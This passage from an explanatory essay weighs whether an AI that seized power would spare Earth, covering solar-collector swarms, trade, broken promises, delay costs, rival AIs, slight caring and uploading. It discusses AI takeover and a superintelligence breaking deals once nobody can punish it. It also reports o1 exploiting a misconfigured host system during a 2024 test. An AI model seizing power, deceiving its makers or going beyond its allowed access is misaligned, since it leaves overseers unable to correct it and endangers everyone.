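| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
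| All the light through a gap at Mercury's distance | 5 × 10²¹ W | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | $2.3 million |

The last row is much larger because the Sun is a wide disc rather than a point. Light bound for the Earth fills a circle about 430,000 kilometres in radius as it crosses Mercury's orbit, and a swarm there would have to keep the whole circle clear. Most of the light passing through the circle would miss the Earth, but collectors farther out could catch it.

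Arnault does give money away, and he might well pay $77 to save a species. Yudkowsky accepts that he does some good, but says the comparison makes only the narrower point that a mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it has no interest in. Random generosity wouldn't help either, because Arnault would run out of money after about 2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more than 2 billion things he could spend it on. This is a good answer to anyone relying on the size of the solar system alone, because an AI would still need a reason to spare the Earth even if doing so took only a small share of its resources.

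An AI might stop at a few gigawatts and never enclose the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI left to run on a solar panel in the woods, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. In a 2024 test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. o1 found a badly configured control system on the host machine and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the answer. It stopped once it had the answer, so the example shows persistence at a task, not a wish for unlimited resources. Yudkowsky's argument about companies is more convincing, because a hundred modest AIs wouldn't protect the Earth from one ambitious AI unless they were able and willing to stop it.

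### Paying for sunlight

People might hope to buy their sunlight from the AI. According to the law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hotdogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes its own 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia works for 25 hours and Sylvania for 45.

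The law assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep what they own. Trade saves Freedonia one hour of labour. If Freedonia could instead seize the food and fuel that sustain Sylvania for 50 hours, and use them for 50 more hours of its own labour, it would gain 50 times as much. Yudkowsky points out that horses went to glue factories when their work was no longer worth their hay, and that European settlers could gain more by taking Native Americans' land than by trading for what they produced. Landry therefore doesn't need to claim that people would have nothing to trade.

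Seizing things has drawbacks too, and an AI only slightly stronger than its neighbours might prefer trade to war. That preference would protect people for as long as they could seriously damage the AI.

People would have more to offer while they could still shut the AI down, and might let it grow in return for a promise to leave the Earth alone. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to honour the deal once nobody could punish it. They also doubt that it would value honesty for its own sake. Even if some AIs would keep their word, people couldn't tell which, much as a buyer who knows nothing about cars can't tell an honest dealer from a crook.

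Two superintelligences might be able to make binding deals, because each could examine how the other makes decisions. Researchers at MIRI wrote a program called FairBot that cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. People can't examine an AI's decision-making in this way, so the method doesn't help them directly.

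### Starting on Earth or in space

An AI's industry will begin on Earth, which already has factories and mines, and air and water to cool them. Mercury has no air or water, but it gets far more sunlight, and lifting a kilogram off it takes about a seventh of the energy needed on Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), describe how machines could take Mercury apart to build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors powers the mining for the next. If each round of mining, building and launching takes five years, the job takes 31 years, and most of the material moves in the last four. Unless the swarm had a gap to let sunlight through to Earth, the planet's sunlight would hardly change for the first 27 years and would then almost disappear.

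The living world is also worth more to an AI as fuel early on. Soares recalls in *But why would the AI kill us?* that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he says he hasn't checked the figure for years. This agrees with Freitas's estimate that burning all living things would release 10²³ joules. That is more than a week of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, but a swarm of collectors around the Sun would gather as much in about a quarter of a millisecond.

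Even if an AI started in space, the Earth wouldn't be safe for good. The Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets, and pulling it apart against its own gravity would take roughly a week of the Sun's full output. An AI that had already enclosed the Sun would easily have enough energy to do this. As in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of a universe with two regions, it would later use the Earth's material too unless it valued the Earth as it is.

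### What a delay costs

An AI that left the Earth livable would permanently give up some resources, such as the sunlight that reaches it. The AI would also grow more slowly at first, because it would have to limit its industry on Earth.

If an AI's industry started at humanity's present energy use and doubled every year until it captured all the Sun's light, it would grow for about 44 years. If sparing the Earth delayed that growth by a year, the industry would be half the size it could have been throughout this period. But once it reached the limit, its total loss would be only one year of full output.

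The Sun should keep shining for about another 5 billion years, so a year's delay would lose about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the light the AI could collect. Permanently giving up the sunlight that reaches Earth would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, so a delay would lose the AI more light only if it lasted longer than 2.3 years.

The comparison changes for an AI that wants every galaxy it can reach. It has more to gain overall, but it permanently loses access to some galaxies while it waits. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, nothing leaving now can reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light years away. Each year, that distance shrinks by roughly one light year, which reduces the reachable volume by a fraction of about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

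| What the AI wants | Cost of giving up Earth's sunlight | Cost of one month's delay | Cost of one year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the Sun's future light | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Every galaxy it can reach | about 10⁻³⁰ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's light until a deadline in 1,000 years | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
| The Sun's light, valued 10% less for each year it has to wait | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻³ | 0.1 |

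A patient AI could therefore spare the Earth and lose less than a billionth of what it wants, as long as the delay was under a few years. An impatient one would lose a tenth by waiting a year. The table is also based on the assumption that twice the resources are always worth twice as much. If extra resources mattered less to an AI as it grew, it would lose even less by giving up the Earth's sunlight.

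Christiano guessed in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year". In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

Both estimates assume very fast growth. Freitas's limit of 10¹⁵ watts would allow energy use on Earth to reach about 50 times today's level. An AI that ignored people might fit in another five doublings before it had to leave, reaching 1,600 times today's level. If it did those five doublings in space instead, the delay would be five times the difference between the doubling times. If doubling took a year on Earth and 18 months in space, the delay would be two and a half years. For the delay to stay under a month, each doubling in space could take only six days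 longer than on Earth. That is plausible for an industry that doubles every few weeks, but not for the yearly doublings Binder estimates. Even with a ten-year delay, a patient AI would lose only about 2 billionths of the Sun's future light.

### A race between AIs

An AI with rivals loses much more by delaying. Suppose two AIs are the same size and both double every year. If one waits a month to protect people, it ends up with 48.6% of their combined resources instead of 50%. If it waits a year, it ends up with a third. By waiting a month, it loses nearly 3% of its share, more than a billion times what a patient AI with no rival would lose from the same delay.

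Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, the winner could spare the Earth with little loss to itself. Christiano thinks that, on views like Soares's, sparing the Earth would delay the winner by only hours or days.

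Rival AIs might also agree to slow down. If superintelligences can check each other's intentions as well as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, an AI that cared about people could offer the others something small in return for waiting a month. But at least one of them would have to care about people, and they would have to reach an agreement before the race ruined the Earth.

### How much concern would be enough

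If sparing the Earth would take so small a share of an AI's resources, an AI that cared about people only slightly might do it. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend far more on many goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. He expects AIs to have messy preferences too. People would also be unusually prominent in an AI's history because their civilisation created it. He doesn't see how anyone could be confident that an AI would care about people less than a trillionth as much as about everything else.

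Greenblatt considers the case where AIs with goals their developers didn't intend have seized nearly all power. He gives an 85% chance that these AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The AIs might be impatient, locked in a race, or never get round to it, since people and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities. The chance that the AIs have a slight motive and that it is enough is therefore roughly 70% (85% × 80%).

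Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. After adding the risk from AIs that want people dead and AIs that kill people to win or keep power, he puts the total chance of extinction at about 25% and expects about half of all people to die.

One reader of Greenblatt's notes followed the same reasoning but gave only a 10 to 15% chance that the AIs would care even slightly about people. That lowers the chance that slight concern saves people from 70% to about 10%, so the result depends heavily on a guess about what future AIs would care about.

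Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that human survival is possible but think AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

Human kindness to weaker creatures is evidence for Christiano's view, but it comes from a single species. Today's AIs learn from human writing, and companies train them to be helpful, so even an AI that went badly wrong could keep some concern for people. But training could also teach an AI merely to appear kind while people are in charge. Neither possibility justifies near-certainty that everyone would live or that everyone would die.

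A slight preference also protects people only if the AI has no stronger preference that conflicts with it. Many people care about animals but spend far more on meat than on animal welfare. Christiano himself suggests that an AI might dislike people or want to turn Earth specifically into a giant data centre, in which case the energy around other stars would make no difference.

### Caring in the wrong way

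Yudkowsky and Soares also argue, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, that an AI could care slightly about people and still do terrible things to them. People who want to conserve nature might still get rid of mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to conserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences.

An AI might want people to get what they want and still produce a bad outcome. It could grant every wish, including the first one anyone makes for everybody to die. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. Or it could count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate how many kinds of caring there are, not as forecasts.

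They are right that slight concern doesn't guarantee a good future. But keeping Earth livable is much easier than giving people wonderful lives. An AI that cared what people wanted could ask them, and nearly everyone would ask not to be killed. If it was unsure how to help, it could leave them alone. Most of the examples also require the AI to interfere in people's lives, which takes more effort than leaving a gap in a swarm. The reply is much stronger if the AI cares only about something connected with people, such as human DNA or smiling faces, because it could satisfy that preference without keeping anyone alive.

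### Caution about other powers

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them in case someone else did. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, objected in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* that Soares had left out the value of people for trade and science, and an AI's uncertainty about how other powerful beings might respond. Aliens it met later might trade for living humans, or refuse to trust an AI that had wiped out its makers.

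Christiano describes a stranger possibility, in which a civilisation that had survived could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their creators, and give resources to those that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a test would have a reason to be kind. *Message to Any Future AI* uses similar arguments to try to persuade even an AI that only wants paperclips that it should preserve people. It was published openly so that a future AI might read it.

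Even if these reasons are very weak, they could be enough for an AI to spare the Earth. Suppose sparing it takes a billionth of the AI's resources, and there is a one-in-a-million chance that doing so will later increase those resources by 1%. The expected gain is 10⁻⁸ of its resources, ten times the amount it gives up.

However, other tiny probabilities could cancel this one out. The AI might be just as likely to meet a power that rewarded it for growing quickly, so it would need some reason to expect more from kindness. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would record people's brains and sell the records to aliens, but says that one of the more abstract theories of cooperation between distant civilisations looks like "mumbojumbo" to him. Even if an alien buyer is likely, the AI may only have to keep the records, not the people or the Earth.

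Shulman also answered Soares's worry that surviving people might build a rival superintelligence, pointing out that an AI could assign several AI guards to each person. At a kilowatt each, two guards for each of 8 billion people would use 1.6 × 10¹³ watts, a little less than humanity's present energy use and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the Sun's output. Guarding people would therefore be a small burden for an AI with a swarm, but a large one for an AI that had only just taken control and still relied on today's power stations.

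### Shelters and copies

An AI that wanted people to survive wouldn't have to preserve the Earth. Greenblatt notes that it could boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or it could *upload* them, which means scanning their brains and running them as software. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take nearer a trillionth. An AI that cared very little about people might therefore upload them, and one that cared slightly more might build shelters.

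Building shelters for everyone would be a serious burden early on. If each person needed 10 tonnes of steel, 8 billion people would need 80 billion tonnes, about 42 years of the world's present output. An industry 50 times larger would still need ten months of its entire output. A shelter for 10,000 people would take about half an hour of present output. An AI that wanted the human species to continue, but didn't much care about individuals, could save a small group and let almost everyone else die.

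*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives a more hopeful account of how survivors would live. It argues that a superintelligence would have no use for people, and so no reason to mistreat them as farmers mistreat animals. If it kept them at all, it could look after them very well with few extra resources. People would still have almost none of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach and no way to get more. In a comment on the post, a supporter of this view suggested that the most efficient plan might be to digitise everyone at once, so that industry could start on Earth immediately, and to rebuild their bodies later. An AI less willing to devote resources to people could let everyone now alive die and recreate humanity from genetic data and internet archives.

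Whether uploading saves anyone depends on what makes someone the same person. Greenblatt counts it as survival if the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection, and as death otherwise. One reader of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, discussing whether future technology could restore frozen brains, said that a copy with similar memories would be more like a twin brother. On that view, an AI that uploaded the whole population would have killed everyone.

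Soares has another reason for counting most of these outcomes as losses. He cares mainly about what becomes of the universe, so he would still consider survival on "a spare asteroid-turned-computer" or in an alien zoo a disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares also call confining humanity to a terrarium a tragedy, because people could have filled the stars with life. Shulman objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He therefore argued that anyone who warns the public that AI will kill everyone should mean it literally.
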